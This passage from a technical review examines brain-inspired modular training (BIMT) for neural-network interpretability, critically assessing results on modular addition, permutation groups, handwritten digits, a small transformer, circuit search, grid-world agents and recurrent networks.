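Work on a different network suggests a better explanation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on addition modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm. The network stores each number a as a position on a circle, given by cos(wa) and sin(wa). It does this for a handful of frequencies w = 2πk/p, where p is the modulus and k a whole number. It then combines the positions of a and b into that of a + b, using the school formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score that adds up one cosine per frequency. Leaving out the weight of each frequency, this is

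$$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{p}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Every cosine equals 1 at the right answer, so the right answer always gets the highest total. But with a single frequency and a modulus of 59, the closest wrong answer scores cos(2π/59), only about 0.006 less. Adding frequencies helps because each one gives high scores to different wrong answers. In an example from Nanda and colleagues with modulus 113, an answer that is off by eight scores 0.998 at frequency k = 14 but −0.990 at k = 35, so its total is far below the right answer's.

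The same arithmetic for modulus 59 shows what happens when a frequency is missing. I­n this illustration the frequencies are 1, 4 and 16, which need not be those of the BIMT network:

| Frequencies in the sum | Lead of the right answer over its nearest rival |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.006 |
| 1 and 4 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 16 | 0.10 |
| 1 and 16 | 0.23 |
| 1, 4 and 16 | 1.12 |

Removing any one of the three frequencies cuts the correct answer's lead to a fifth or less. The network would still get every answer right if its cosines were exact, but a trained network only approximates them, and with such a small lead, modest errors can make a wrong answer score highest. A network could make up for a small lead by scaling up its weights, but BIMT penalizes large weights.

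On this account, each module of the BIMT network handles roughly one frequency and rules out answers that the others cannot, which would explain why all three are necessary. Similarly, in the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, removing any one of the five main frequencies raised the loss significantly, while removing all frequencies except those five lowered it slightly. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues describe the three modules as three different "faithful group representations", which for a prime modulus is nearly equivalent to three frequencies.

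This remains an interpretation, because Liu and colleagues did not check whether the modules' scores follow cosines. An MLP also need not use the same algorithm as a transformer. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier findings that one-layer MLPs used a number of frequencies equal to about half the modulus, which would be 29 for modulus 59, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. Removing a module also gives the later layers values that did not occur in training, which may have caused some of the errors.

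One could test the two explanations by looking at the wrong answers. If the scores are sums of cosines, the wrong answers after removing module A should be ones that score almost as high as the correct answer at the frequencies of B and C. They would differ from the correct answer by the same few amounts, whichever two numbers are being added.

As a further argument for voting, Liu and colleagues report that networks trained from other seeds usually had an odd number of modules. An odd number prevents ties between two options, but it is much less useful with 59 options. The five transformers that Nanda and colleagues examined had five, four, three, four and four main frequencies, so odd numbers were no more common than even ones.

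### Permutations of four objects

There are 24 ways of rearranging four objects, and performing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the same 24. These rearrangements, or permutations, form the group S₄. Liu and colleagues trained a network to take two permutations and output their combination, with the same settings as for modular addition. The network again reached 100 per cent accuracy under all three training methods. In the BIMT graph, only nine of the embedding neurons were active.

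The nine active neurons seemed significant because of a theory about how networks learn group operations. A representation of a group assigns a matrix to each element, so that combining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks learn group operations by storing these matrices and multiplying them. Each permutation in S₄ corresponds to a rotation or reflection that rearranges the four corners of a tetrahedron, so it can be described by a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries. Liu and colleagues wrote that the nine active neurons agreed exactly with the theory.

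A test in their appendix undermines this claim. Liu and colleagues searched for the linear map that best converts the nine matrix entries into the nine neuron values, and measured the error on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The search reached the same minimum error, 0.56, from 100 different starting points. They concluded that the embedding is not a linear transformation of the 3 × 3 representation.

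The match is hardly better than chance. Each neuron has 24 values, one for each permutation, and the linear map combines nine patterns to approximate them. Nine independent patterns account on average for 9/24 of the sum of squares of a random list of 24 numbers, which leaves an error of about 0.63. The trained embedding did only slightly better than that. Neuron 22 could not have fitted at all, because it is +1 for even permutations and −1 for odd ones, and by a standard theorem this pattern is uncorrelated with every entry of the 3 × 3 matrices. So the nine neurons are one sign neuron and eight others, and their number matches the number of matrix entries by coincidence.

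The other eight are zero for some permutations and close to +1 or −1 for the rest. Liu and colleagues noted that they correspond to subgroups or cosets of S₄. A subgroup is a set of permutations in which combining any two gives another in the set, such as the six that leave object 4 in place. A coset is a shifted copy of a subgroup, such as the six permutations that move object 4 to the first position.

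Later the same year, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment of Chughtai and colleagues on permutations of five and six objects. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, they concluded that ordinary networks solve such tasks with a different algorithm, in which cosets are central. For example, a neuron may have to determine whether the combined permutation takes object 1 to position 5. The first permutation moves object 1 to an intermediate position, and the second must then move the object in that position to position 5. The neuron gives each intermediate position a number. It then takes the difference between the number for the position where the first permutation puts object 1 and the number for the position that the second permutation sends to position 5. The difference is zero exactly when the two positions match.

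A ReLU passes on only positive results, so a second neuron with reversed signs is needed to detect the other mismatches. Together, such pairs rule out every wrong answer. The network multiplies no matrices, and the sign representation was the only one that Stander and colleagues found in the weights.

Stander and colleagues tested this account by changing the networks. If it is right, replacing the ReLU with the absolute value should help, because one neuron could then detect every mismatch by itself. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent and the loss fell sharply. Reversing the sign of one permutation's contribution should spoil the cancellation, and accuracy did fall to zero. Reversing both signs made no difference. These results are much stronger evidence than a matching number of neurons. The researchers also found that most of the evidence that the networks multiply matrices fitted their own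 account equally well, and warned that more than one theory can be consistent with the same observations.

According to *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (Jeong, Kim and Hwang, 2026), a 2025 paper by Wu and colleagues reconciles the two accounts. Jeong and colleagues calculate in advance where a network's embeddings should end up. They argue that a d × d representation takes up d² dimensions, and that the network needs all of them for the best solution. For permutations of five objects, this gives 16 dimensions out of 120. When they confined the embeddings to those 16 dimensions, the typical network generalised after 150 training steps instead of about 64,000.

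For S₄, the same rule gives a minimum of nine dimensions, those of a single 3 × 3 representation. Nine, the number Liu and colleagues had in mind, is therefore a reasonable target for a network on this task, but the BIMT network did not end up with those nine dimensions. S₄ also has a second 3 × 3 representation and some smaller ones, and Liu and colleagues suspected that the network combined several of these representations.

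The L1 penalty encourages this. By an entropy-based measure, the learned embedding effectively used about 80 of its 216 values, compared with 108 to 153 for three versions of the tetrahedron representation. If this explanation is right, BIMT changes what a network learns as well as how it looks, and a network trained with it may solve a task differently from an ordinary network.

BIMT did make the patterns easy to find. Stander and colleagues had to search through all 156 subgroups of the group of permutations of five objects to identify what each neuron responded to, whereas Liu and colleagues could see this by plotting nine neurons. Liu and colleagues then mistakenly took the number of neurons as confirmation of a theory.

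### How much plain L1 achieves

The modularity score Q was highest for BIMT on every task. But a plain L1 penalty already produced a large part of the increase on most of them:

| Task | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence formula | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
| Feature-sharing formula | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Compositionality formula | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two moons | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
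| Modular addition | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Permutations | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |

L1 alone accounts for about 71 per cent of the rise from ordinary training to BIMT on modular addition, 48 per cent on permutations, and between 74 and 82 per cent on the three formulas. L1 made no difference on the two-moon task.

BIMT's advantage over L1 is convincing for the two arithmetic tasks, where it is several times the spread between seeds (about 0.03 for modular addition and 0.04 for permutations). It is less convincing for the independence formula, where the difference is 0.07 and the spread is 0.04 in each group. Liu and colleagues did not compare the networks with shuffled copies, so part of the increase may reflect sparser wiring.

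### The same task, different graphs

A drawing of a network is less useful if it changes with each training run. Liu and colleagues tested for this on modular addition by adding a little noise to the same random initial weights before each run. Noise with a standard deviation of only 10⁻⁶ considerably changed the final graph between the second hidden layer and the output, although the modules mostly stayed in place. They conjecture that training passes through many branching points, where a tiny difference determines how the network develops. The swaps may well contribute, since a small change in the weights can determine whether a swap happens.

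Different seeds produced a wider variety of graphs, but Liu and colleagues replied that the broad structure recurs. The networks all looked like trees and contained many copies of one pattern, in which three neurons in the first hidden layer connect to one in the second.

A journal referee expected the variety of structures to grow with the size of the network, which would leave little hope of finding a typical structure in a large one. Liu and colleagues replied that theoretical work would first be needed to determine which networks are equivalent, and so whether a change in the graph is superficial or fundamental.

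Many of the changes may be superficial. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained from different seeds used different frequencies but the same algorithm. Jeong and colleagues found that changing which examples a network trained on shifted when it generalised by tens of thousands of steps, but the embeddings ended up in the same subspace. The algorithm may therefore stay the same from run to run while the wiring that implements it varies.

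That is reassuring about the networks, but less reassuring about reading them from a drawing. Two graphs of modular addition can look different because they use different frequencies, and a reader who does not already know about frequencies cannot tell that they do the same thing. Q does not help either, because it varied little between seeds on this task (0.535 ± 0.027) even though the graphs differed.

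## Handwritten digits, a two-layer transformer and a test with automated circuit search

A reader can say in advance what a network should compute for a formula or a clock sum, but nobody can write down a formula for recognizing a handwritten 8. Liu and colleagues tried BIMT on that problem with MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images of the digits 0 to 9. They also fitted the method to a small transformer. The drawings of both networks show which neurons are in use, but they explain less about what those neurons do than the drawings of the formula networks. These are the averages over five seeds:

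| Network | Measure | Ordinary training | L1 penalty | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Accuracy | 98.5 ± 0.2% | 98.4 ± 0.3% | 98.2 ± 0.3% |
| Digits | Q | 0.073 ± 0.005 | 0.099 ± 0.008 | 0.238 ± 0.021 |
| Transformer | Loss | (7.8 ± 1.8) × 10⁻⁵ | (7.2 ± 1.0) × 10⁻⁵ | (1.8 ± 0.4) × 10⁻⁴ |
| Transformer | Q | 0.085 ± 0.014 | 0.083 ± 0.010 | 0.161 ± 0.013 |

### Digits on stacked grids

An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, and an ordinary MLP receives it as a list of 784 numbers. If BIMT placed that list in a row of width 2, the ends of a vertical stroke 20 pixels long would lie about 1.4 apart, but the ends of an equally long horizontal stroke only 0.05 apart. The penalty would then be far larger for detecting vertical strokes, for no good reason. Both strokes have the same length on a grid, so Liu and colleagues used stacked grids for images. They also stopped the pixels from swapping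 places, because swaps would have scrambled the image.

During training, the network's field of view shrank towards the middle of the image. Pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are always zero, so a connection from one of them has no effect on the output. Only the penalty acts on its weight, which shrinks to zero. A plain L1 penalty would do the same, so the shrinking field of view isn't evidence that the length term had an effect.

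Liu and colleagues ranked the first layer's neurons by the sum of their absolute weights to see what the layer had learned, and found 38 with large scores. When plotted as images, the weights of these neurons looked more complex than edge detectors, with some structure that stretched across the digit. The researchers compared these patterns to the middle and later features of a convolutional network, an image network in which each neuron takes input from a small patch. They did not say what any of the 38 neurons detects.

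The swaps also moved the outputs for 1 and 7 next to each other, probably because the digits look alike. This is weak evidence of order in the network. If the ten outputs are in a row, two particular digits are side by side in one out of five random orders, and a reader could have noticed another similar pair instead, such as 4 and 9 or 3 and 8.

In the drawing, most weights in the middle layer are negative and most in the last layer are positive. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network works by "pattern mismatching", meaning that it classifies an image as an 8 because the image lacks certain patterns, not because it has the patterns of an 8.

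Liu and colleagues plotted the sizes of the positive and negative weights to check the drawing, but they describe that plot with the signs reversed, with positive weights dominating the middle layer and negative weights dominating the last. Their interpretation can still hold in either case, because a path with one negative and one positive weight has a negative effect overall, whichever comes first, so a stronger first-layer feature lowers the digit's score.

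However, a first-layer neuron may respond to missing ink. For example, a neuron might be active when the centre of the image is empty. If it lowers the score for 8, ink in the centre counts in favour of 8, which is ordinary pattern matching. The signs of the later weights therefore cannot settle the question unless it is also known what the first-layer neurons respond to. The network starts with roughly equal numbers of positive and negative weights, and Liu and colleagues did not know why that balance shifts during training or whether it shifts in other networks too.

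Accuracy fell only slightly. On the 10,000 images of the standard MNIST test set, 98.2 per cent accuracy means about 180 mistakes instead of 150, a difference no larger than the spread between seeds. But MNIST is so easy that even a simple network gets close to perfect accuracy, which makes it a weak test of whether the training method reduces accuracy.

The modularity score Q more than tripled, to 0.238, but this is still lower than BIMT's score on any of the formula or arithmetic tasks. A plain L1 penalty produced only about 16 per cent of the increase, compared with about three quarters or more on the formulas. The length penalty and the swaps therefore made much more difference on this larger network.

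The meaning of the increase is also unclear, because purely local wiring can raise Q without any modules. In a ring of 100 neurons, each connected only to its two neighbours, no group stands out. Yet cutting the ring into ten arcs of ten neurons gives a Q of 0.8, since 90 of the 100 connections fall inside an arc and only 10 would by chance. A digit network with short connections could score well for the same reason. Liu and colleagues identify no part of their digit network that handles, say, loops or straight strokes.

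### Regression from a single example

The transformer's task was in-context linear regression. The network receives one worked example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, followed by a new number x, and has to predict wx. If x₁ is 2, y₁ is 3 and x is 1.2, then w is 1.5 and the answer is 1.8. Because w changes from one sequence to the next, the network cannot store it in its weights and has to work it out from the example, which is why this is called in-context learning. Normally x and w would be lists of numbers and there would be several examples, but Liu and colleagues used single numbers and one example to keep the problem as simple as possible.

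A transformer represents each item in a sequence by a list of numbers, 32 here. An attention layer carries information from one item to another, and an MLP then processes each item separately. The test network had two such pairs. Liu and colleagues applied the length penalty to every matrix of trainable weights, including those in the attention layers. Swapping neurons was harder because a swap must leave the output unchanged, and a transformer allows fewer such swaps than an MLP.

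BIMT can swap neurons only within an attention head, or swap whole heads. A head determines how much one item draws on another by multiplying the matching entries of two short lists, a query and a key, and adding up the products. Swapping two neurons within a head only reorders the terms of that sum, but swapping neurons between two heads would change both sums. The test network had a single head per layer, so this restriction had no effect. In a layer with 12 heads of 64 neurons, each neuron would have 63 possible swap partners instead of 767, and related neurons in different heads might never end up side by side.

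Residual connections are a more serious obstacle. In an MLP, each layer computes a new set of values, so BIMT can order the neurons in each layer independently. In a transformer, residual connections add each layer's output to its input, entry by entry, and pass the sum to the next layer. All the layers along this path must therefore keep their entries in the same order.

This gets harder with depth. Suppose one layer combines entries a and b, another combines b and c, and a third combines a and c. Only two of these pairs can be adjacent when the three entries are in a row, so one layer will have a long connection whatever the order. An MLP could avoid this by rearranging its neurons between layers. A transformer with more layers has more of these conflicts, and a swap that shortens the wiring in one layer may lengthen it in several others.

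Liu and colleagues also removed LayerNorm, a standard component that shifts and rescales each list of values to a mean of zero and a fixed spread. LayerNorm works against sparsity because it can make inactive neurons active, as when it turns the list 4, 0, 0, 0 into roughly 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58. It also weakens the penalty, because shrinking all the weights in front of it by the same factor reduces the penalty but hardly changes the output. Removing it worked for two layers, but deep transformers usually rely on some form of normalization to keep training stable. A larger version of BIMT would therefore need another solution, which they left for future work.

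After training, the network was extremely sparse and still predicted well. Its loss was 2.3 times that of ordinary training, so the typical error rose from about 0.009 to 0.013. Plain L1 did not measurably increase the loss, but it did not raise Q either, so the whole increase in Q came from the length penalty and the swaps. BIMT's Q was 0.161, its lowest on any task.

The drawing makes it easy to see which neurons are active, but finding the multiplier w among them was harder. According to Liu and colleagues, a 2022 study by Akyürek and colleagues found that transformers on this kind of task encode w linearly, so a weighted sum of activations recovers it. In the BIMT network, several neurons correlated with w, but none determined it alone, and pairs of neurons carried the information nonlinearly. BIMT may have produced a code that uses fewer neurons but is harder to decode.

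Another possibility is that the network never fully computes w. The correct answer is y₁x/x₁, which a network can calculate without w by dividing x by x₁ and then multiplying by y₁. Ablation could help decide between these explanations, but Liu and colleagues relied on correlations and plots.

The task becomes much harder if x₁ can be close to zero, since the answer requires dividing by it. When Liu and colleagues drew the inputs from between −1 and 1 instead of between 1 and 3, predictions were good for large x₁ and bad for small x₁. (The main text gives 1 to 3 as the range for w instead of the inputs, but only the appendix's version avoids dividing by numbers near zero.) An ordinary transformer would also have to divide by x₁, so the failure is weak evidence about BIMT.

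### Patching activations to find a circuit

Visible modules would be more useful if they also helped other methods of interpretation. In January 2024, Nainani, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tested whether they do by running an automated search for circuits on networks trained on handwritten digits. The search follows a method by Conmy and colleagues that automates the slowest part of finding circuits, which is testing a network's components one at a time. The search does not use the drawing of the network, so any benefit from BIMT would have to come from the network itself.

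Nainani trained five MLPs, one with each of the methods that Liu and colleagues had compared on their regression problem, from no penalty to full BIMT. Nainani used the default settings in Liu and colleagues' code, and wanted to find one circuit that detects circles and another that detects straight lines.

The search relies on activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. For circles it works as follows:

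1. Choose two images that differ mainly in the feature of interest. An 8 has closed loops and serves as the clean input, while a 3 has a similar shape without them and serves as the corrupted input.
2. Run the network on the 8 and store the activation of every neuron, along with the logits, the ten scores from which the network picks its answer.
3. Run the network on the 3, but replace the activation of one neuron with the value stored from the 8. Let the later layers carry on from there.
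4. Measure how far the resulting logits are from those for the 8, by squaring the ten differences, adding them up and taking the square root.
5. Repeat this for every neuron and for many pairs of images. The neurons in each layer with the smallest average distance form the circuit.

Suppose only the scores for 3 and 8 matter. The image of an 8 gets scores of 1 and 9, and the image of a 3 gets 8 and 2, so the distance between the two pairs of scores is 9.9. If patching neuron A changes the scores for the image of the 3 to 5 and 5, the distance falls to 5.7. If patching neuron B changes them to 8 and 3, the distance falls only to 9.2, so neuron A ranks higher.

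Copying activations from the 3 into the run on the 8 would remove the feature, as ablation does, and Nainani notes that this tends to miss important neurons when a network has spare copies of them. Copying from the 8 into the run on the 3 restores the feature instead, which avoids much of this problem.

Pairs of 5 and 6 served as a further test for circles. For straight lines, the clean digits were 1, 4 and 7, paired with 3 or 9. These pairs only partly isolate the feature. A 4 and a 9 differ in whether the loop at the top is closed, so the search for lines may partly repeat the search for circles in reverse. The search for circles finds whatever circuit distinguishes an 8 from a 3, and that circuit need not detect circles. Testing it on the digit 0, which has a loop but was in none of the pairs, would have been a good check.

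### Better circuits, mostly thanks to L1

In Nainani's results, a low logit difference means the circuit reproduces the full network's output well. Sparsity runs from 0 to 1, and a high value means the circuit has few connections.

| Training | Circles: logit difference | Search time (s) | Sparsity | Lines: logit difference | Search time (s) | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 95.4 | 0.864 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.5 | 0.864 |
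| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 94.3 | 0.955 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 86.1 | 0.956 |
| L1 plus swap | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 94.8 | 0.963 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 86.9 | 0.958 |
| L1 plus local | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 94.3 | 0.982 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 86.5 | 0.981 |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 93.8 | 0.986 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 84.5 | 0.984 |

BIMT has the best average in every column. Nainani had considered whether modular training might distort a network and make its circuits harder to find, and these results give no sign of that. But plain L1 achieves most of BIMT's improvement over the dense network, about 86 per cent for circles and 99 per cent for lines, where the intervals for BIMT and L1 overlap almost completely.

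For circles, the intervals for BIMT and L1 do not overlap, but they cover only part of the uncertainty. Nainani obtained them by repeating each measurement 50 times on samples of 500 images, always with the same five networks. They therefore reflect how much the result depends on the choice of images, but not how much retraining the networks from other seeds would change it. Liu and colleagues had found that tiny changes to the initial weights could alter a BIMT network's wiring considerably.

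The L1 and L1 plus swap networks happen to give a rough measure of this variation. Under a plain L1 penalty, swaps change only where neurons are drawn, which doesn't affect activation patching, so these two networks should differ little more than two runs of the same method. Their scores differ by 0.39 for circles and 0.31 for lines. BIMT's lead over L1 plus local on circles is 0.52, not much larger than these differences. Its lead over plain L1 on circles is 1.07, which is more convincing, but one network per method is not enough to establish it.

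The logit difference also depends on the size of the logits. Halving every logit in a network would halve its logit difference, even if the circuit captured no more of the network's behaviour. Penalties on weights tend to shrink a network's outputs, so some of the gap between the dense network and the others may come from scale alone. Dividing by the distance between the clean and corrupted outputs, measured before patching, would correct for this, but Nainani did not do this. Accuracy does not depend on scale in this way, and the accuracies differ much less. The BIMT circuit for circles classified 97.04 per cent of the 3s and 8s correctly, against 96.08 per cent for the L1 circuit, and Nainani calls the two comparable.

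BIMT stands out most for its sparsity. Its circle circuit keeps about 1.4 per cent of the connections, compared with 4.5 per cent under L1. Nearly all of this gain comes from the length penalty, since L1 plus local keeps 1.8 per cent. But as Nainani points out, a network with few connections will also have circuits with few connections. The dense network's sparsity score is the same for both tasks, as expected if the search always keeps the same number of neurons. The measure therefore largely reflects how sparse each network was before the search.

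The search was only about 2 per cent faster on the BIMT network than on the dense one. Nainani expected modularity to narrow the search and takes the shorter times as support. Yet the method tests every neuron, even those with no connections left, so a sparse network needs as many runs as a dense one of the same size. A search that skipped disconnected neurons could save much more time on any sparse network, modular or not.

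Nainani also cautions that a penalty that removes too many neurons may force the remaining ones to respond to several unrelated things, as happens in superposition. The circuit would then be small but hard to interpret, because its neurons would have no simple meaning. Neither Nainani nor Liu and colleagues measured whether this happens under BIMT. One could test it by collecting the images that activate each remaining neuron most strongly and checking whether they have anything in common.

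### What the swaps cost

Nainani also found that training with swaps needed almost 1.5 times as much memory as the other methods. Nainani had expected the neurons' coordinates to take up the extra memory, but L1 plus local also uses coordinates and did not show the same increase. A likely cause is that the program keeps extra copies of the weights while it tries out swaps. If so, better code could reduce the memory needed.

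Swaps also drastically increased the training time, whereas the distance calculation did not. This is surprising because swaps run only about once every 200 steps. If they doubled the training time, for instance, each round of swaps would have to take as long as 200 ordinary steps. The delay matters little on a digit network, but it would matter a great deal on a large model, where training already takes up most of the budget.

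The reported slowdown after training is harder to explain. Classifying 500,000 images took 65.77 seconds with BIMT and 64.65 seconds with L1, a difference of 1.7 per cent, and Nainani concludes that the training method affects the speed of the finished network. But both networks should take the same time, because swapping neurons doesn't change the size of the weight matrices, and standard software takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number. The difference more likely comes from the measurement or details of the code than from BIMT itself.

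### A later test on agents in a grid world

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) adapted BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns to act by trial and reward. Its agents moved around small grids. One had to reach the correct one of two keys, another had to reach a goal while avoiding three moving obstacles, and a third did the same in three dimensions. An MLP with two hidden layers of 32 neurons chose the moves based on the positions of the objects relative to the agent.

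Soligo and colleagues kept the neuron swaps but changed the penalty to a logarithm:

$$L_{cc} = \lambda_{cc}\sum \log\big((d - d_s)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

Here d is the length of a connection, w is its weight, and d_s adjusts how much length counts relative to weight. If the factor in front of |w| is 1, two weights of 0.5 incur a total penalty of 0.81, while a single weight of 1 incurs 0.69. Unlike L1, the logarithm therefore favours dropping one of two connections even when they have the same length. After training, the researchers removed the smallest weights and trained the network further without the penalty so that the remaining weights could recover.

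As the penalty grew stronger, the networks split into modules for the different directions of movement. Swaps placed objects' horizontal coordinates next to the moves left and right, and their vertical coordinates next to the moves up and down. When Soligo and colleagues removed either the distance weighting or the swaps, the networks became less modular. This result supports the design of BIMT on a new kind of task, although the networks were even smaller than the digit network and the task divides naturally by direction. Soligo and colleagues also tested what the modules do by changing weights and watching how the agent behaved, which is stronger evidence than a drawing or a Q score.

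The agents' success rate fell moderately, and the strongest penalties also changed which inputs the networks relied on. In the tasks with obstacles, the modules became fully independent, and the networks relied more on the goal's position and less on the obstacles' positions. This would be expected from separate modules, because avoiding obstacles requires combining horizontal and vertical positions, while finding the direction of the goal does not. For example, an obstacle one step to the right blocks the agent only if it is in the same row, so a module that receives only horizontal positions cannot distinguish it from a harmless obstacle on the diagonal. In the key task, the agent must know which key is the right one to succeed, and both modules kept using that input at every penalty strength.

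Soligo and colleagues also found that maximizing Q locates modules in an MLP poorly. The standard Louvain algorithm, which searches for the division with the highest Q, tended to cut a working module into pieces that spanned too few layers. They therefore merged neighbouring groups whenever this improved a score that combined how much of their connection weight the groups kept inside and how well they matched groups of neurons with correlated activity. Merging raised the average isolation of the modules by 16.8 per cent and their agreement with the activity groups by 33.7 per cent.

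## Recurrent networks trained on cognitive tasks

A recurrent network receives its input one step at a time, and its hidden neurons connect to one another, so their activations at one step affect those at the next. This gives the network a memory, which it needs when the right answer depends on earlier inputs.

Neuroscientists use recurrent networks as simple models of the brain and often train one network on many cognitive tasks. The neurons then tend to form functional modules, groups that are active in the same subtasks, such as remembering a direction. In a brain, neurons that share a function often also sit close together and connect strongly to one another, forming an anatomical module. An ordinary recurrent network cannot have anatomical modules in this sense because its neurons have no positions. Liu, Khona and colleagues tested in *Growing Brains* (October 2023) whether BIMT could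 make functional modules anatomical as well.

### A sheet of 400 neurons

The network had to learn 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. In each task, it received one or two directions and had to respond with a direction. One task required a response in the same direction as the stimulus, another required the opposite direction, and others added a delay during which the network had to remember the stimulus. Many tasks share such steps, so an efficient network would have one group of neurons for each step and reuse it across tasks.

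Liu and colleagues placed 400 hidden neurons on a 20 × 20 grid covering a square with sides of length 1. Their connection cost was

$$\ell_{cc} = \|W\|_1 + \|W_{in}\|_1 + \|W_{out}\|_1 + |b^h|_1 + |b^o|_1 + A\,\|D \odot W\|_1$$

W contains the weights between hidden neurons, W_in the weights from the inputs, W_out the weights to the outputs, and the two b terms the biases. The double bars denote the sum of absolute values, so everything before the last term is a plain L1 penalty. The last term multiplies each weight between hidden neurons by D, the distance between the two neurons along the grid. The total loss and the swaps are unchanged. The main results use A = 1 and a penalty strength λ of 10⁻⁵.

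With these settings, the penalty on a connection between opposite corners is less than three times that on a connection between neighbours. In the formula networks the ratio was up to about 21, so the preference for short wires is much weaker here. (The printed formula for D divides the number of grid steps by 400 instead of 20. This is probably a misprint, since no distance could then exceed 0.1, and Liu and colleagues report connections of length 0.6.)

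After training, only about 100 of the 400 neurons were still important. Liu and colleagues judged importance by task variance, which measures how much a neuron's activity varies during each task, summed over all tasks. The important neurons were in the middle of the sheet, where wires can be shortest. The average distance to a random point is 0.5 from the centre but 1 from a corner. Weights fell quickly with distance, then rose to a second peak at about 0.6, or 12 grid steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that these longer connections probably run between modules.

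### Testing the map against chance

To find functional modules, Liu and colleagues grouped neurons whose activity varied in the same tasks. When they gave each group its own colour on the grid, the colours formed patches. Random colours can also look patchy, so they used two measures to check this impression:

- **Isolated neurons.** A neuron is isolated if none of its eight neighbours on the grid belongs to the same group.
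- **Average cluster size.** This must mean how far a group spreads across the sheet, since the test compares networks whose groups contain the same number of neurons.

Both values should be low if neurons with the same function sit together. Liu and colleagues shuffled the important neurons 10,000 times and computed both values each time. The BIMT network's values were significantly lower than those of the shuffled versions. Networks trained with plain L1 or with no penalty had values within the range expected by chance.

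The other two networks were bound to fail this test because the positions of their neurons had no effect on training. A harder comparison would have been an L1 network with its neurons rearranged to shorten the wires, like the L1 plus swap network in the earlier regression experiment. Without this comparison, it is unclear how much of the order came from the length penalty and how much came from swaps that only sorted existing groups.

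Both measures also depend only on the neurons' positions, but an anatomical module needs strong internal connections too. The connection cost provides indirect evidence of these connections. A neuron's position affects the cost only through its connections to other hidden neurons, so the cost pulls neurons with similar functions together only if they connect to each other or to the same partners.

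A more serious doubt concerns the functional groups themselves. In *Winning the lottery with neural connectivity constraints*, Khona, Chandra and colleagues (2022) trained a pool of hidden neurons, each connected only to itself. The pool learned the same 20 tasks, and grouping its neurons by task variance still produced 12 clusters. These clusters cannot be circuits, because their neurons never exchange signals. Khona and colleagues concluded that task variance may only reflect which neurons receive similar inputs.

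For this reason, Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment on 84 harder tasks that Khona and colleagues had designed. Some require the network to shift its answer by an amount that depends on the length of the delay, and others require the answer to drift steadily in one direction. Pools of unconnected neurons, however large, got no more than half of these tasks right. The BIMT network again passed both tests of spatial order, so the result is less likely to depend on tasks that need no communication between neurons.

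### The claim of better performance

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that their network showed "superior performance by optimally balancing task performance and network sparsity". They plotted network error against two measures of sparsity, the number of active neurons and the total length of the active connections. On the two-dimensional grid, networks trained with BIMT had lower error than those trained with plain L1 at the same sparsity by either measure.

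Total wiring length is an unfair basis for comparing BIMT with L1, because L1 training does nothing to shorten the wires. The number of active neurons is a fairer measure, but BIMT's advantage did not carry over to the other experiments. Its trade-off was only similar to L1's when Liu and colleagues arranged the hidden neurons in a line and when they used the 84 harder tasks. From the results on the harder tasks, they concluded that anatomical modularity need not reduce performance or sparsity.

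In all the experiments, BIMT gave the networks a spatial order with little or no increase in error compared with L1. The experiments do not show a general gain in accuracy. IAIFI, the AI and physics institute to which Liu and Tegmark belong, overstates the result by calling the networks "better at their tasks" in its summary of the paper by Liu and colleagues. Liu and colleagues give no training times, and Nainani had found that swaps drastically slowed training on handwritten digits.

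### Fixed limits on connection length

Khona and colleagues had used a simpler way to keep wires short. They placed the hidden neurons on a sheet and allowed connections only up to a distance d, holding all other weights at zero throughout training. This fixed mask needs no length penalty and no swaps. These are their results on the 84 tasks after 10,000 training steps:

| Network | Hidden neurons | Nonzero weights | Performance |
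|---|---|---|---|
| Mask, d = 6 | 2,500 | 617,000 | 0.799 |
| Mask, d = 10 | 2,500 | 1.13 million | 0.815 |
| Fully connected | 676 | 547,000 | 0.69 |
| Fully connected | 2,500 | 6.58 million | 0.71 |
| L1, best of four strengths | 2,500 | 1.02 million | 0.73 |

The masked networks performed clearly better than the others, with far fewer weights than the large fully connected network. But in most cases, the same number of random connections worked almost as well as local ones, so most of the benefit came from having few connections rather than short ones. Clune and colleagues had found similar evidence in a control experiment with evolved networks.

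### Adding communication to distance

In November 2023, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues published another approach, the spatially embedded recurrent network, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. A follow-up by the same group, *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), describes how it works. The network has 100 hidden neurons at fixed positions in a three-dimensional box. In each trial, it receives a goal location, must retain it through a delay, and then selects whichever of two options is closer to the goal.

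The penalty on each connection is its absolute weight times its length times the communicability between the two neurons, which estimates how easily signals can travel between them by any route. After adjusting for each neuron's total connection strength, communicability counts a direct connection at its full weight, a route of two connections at half the product of their weights, a route of three at a sixth of the product, and so on. The penalty is therefore highest for a long connection between two neurons that already have many other routes between them. BIMT, by contrast, penalizes a long connection equally whether or not other routes exist.

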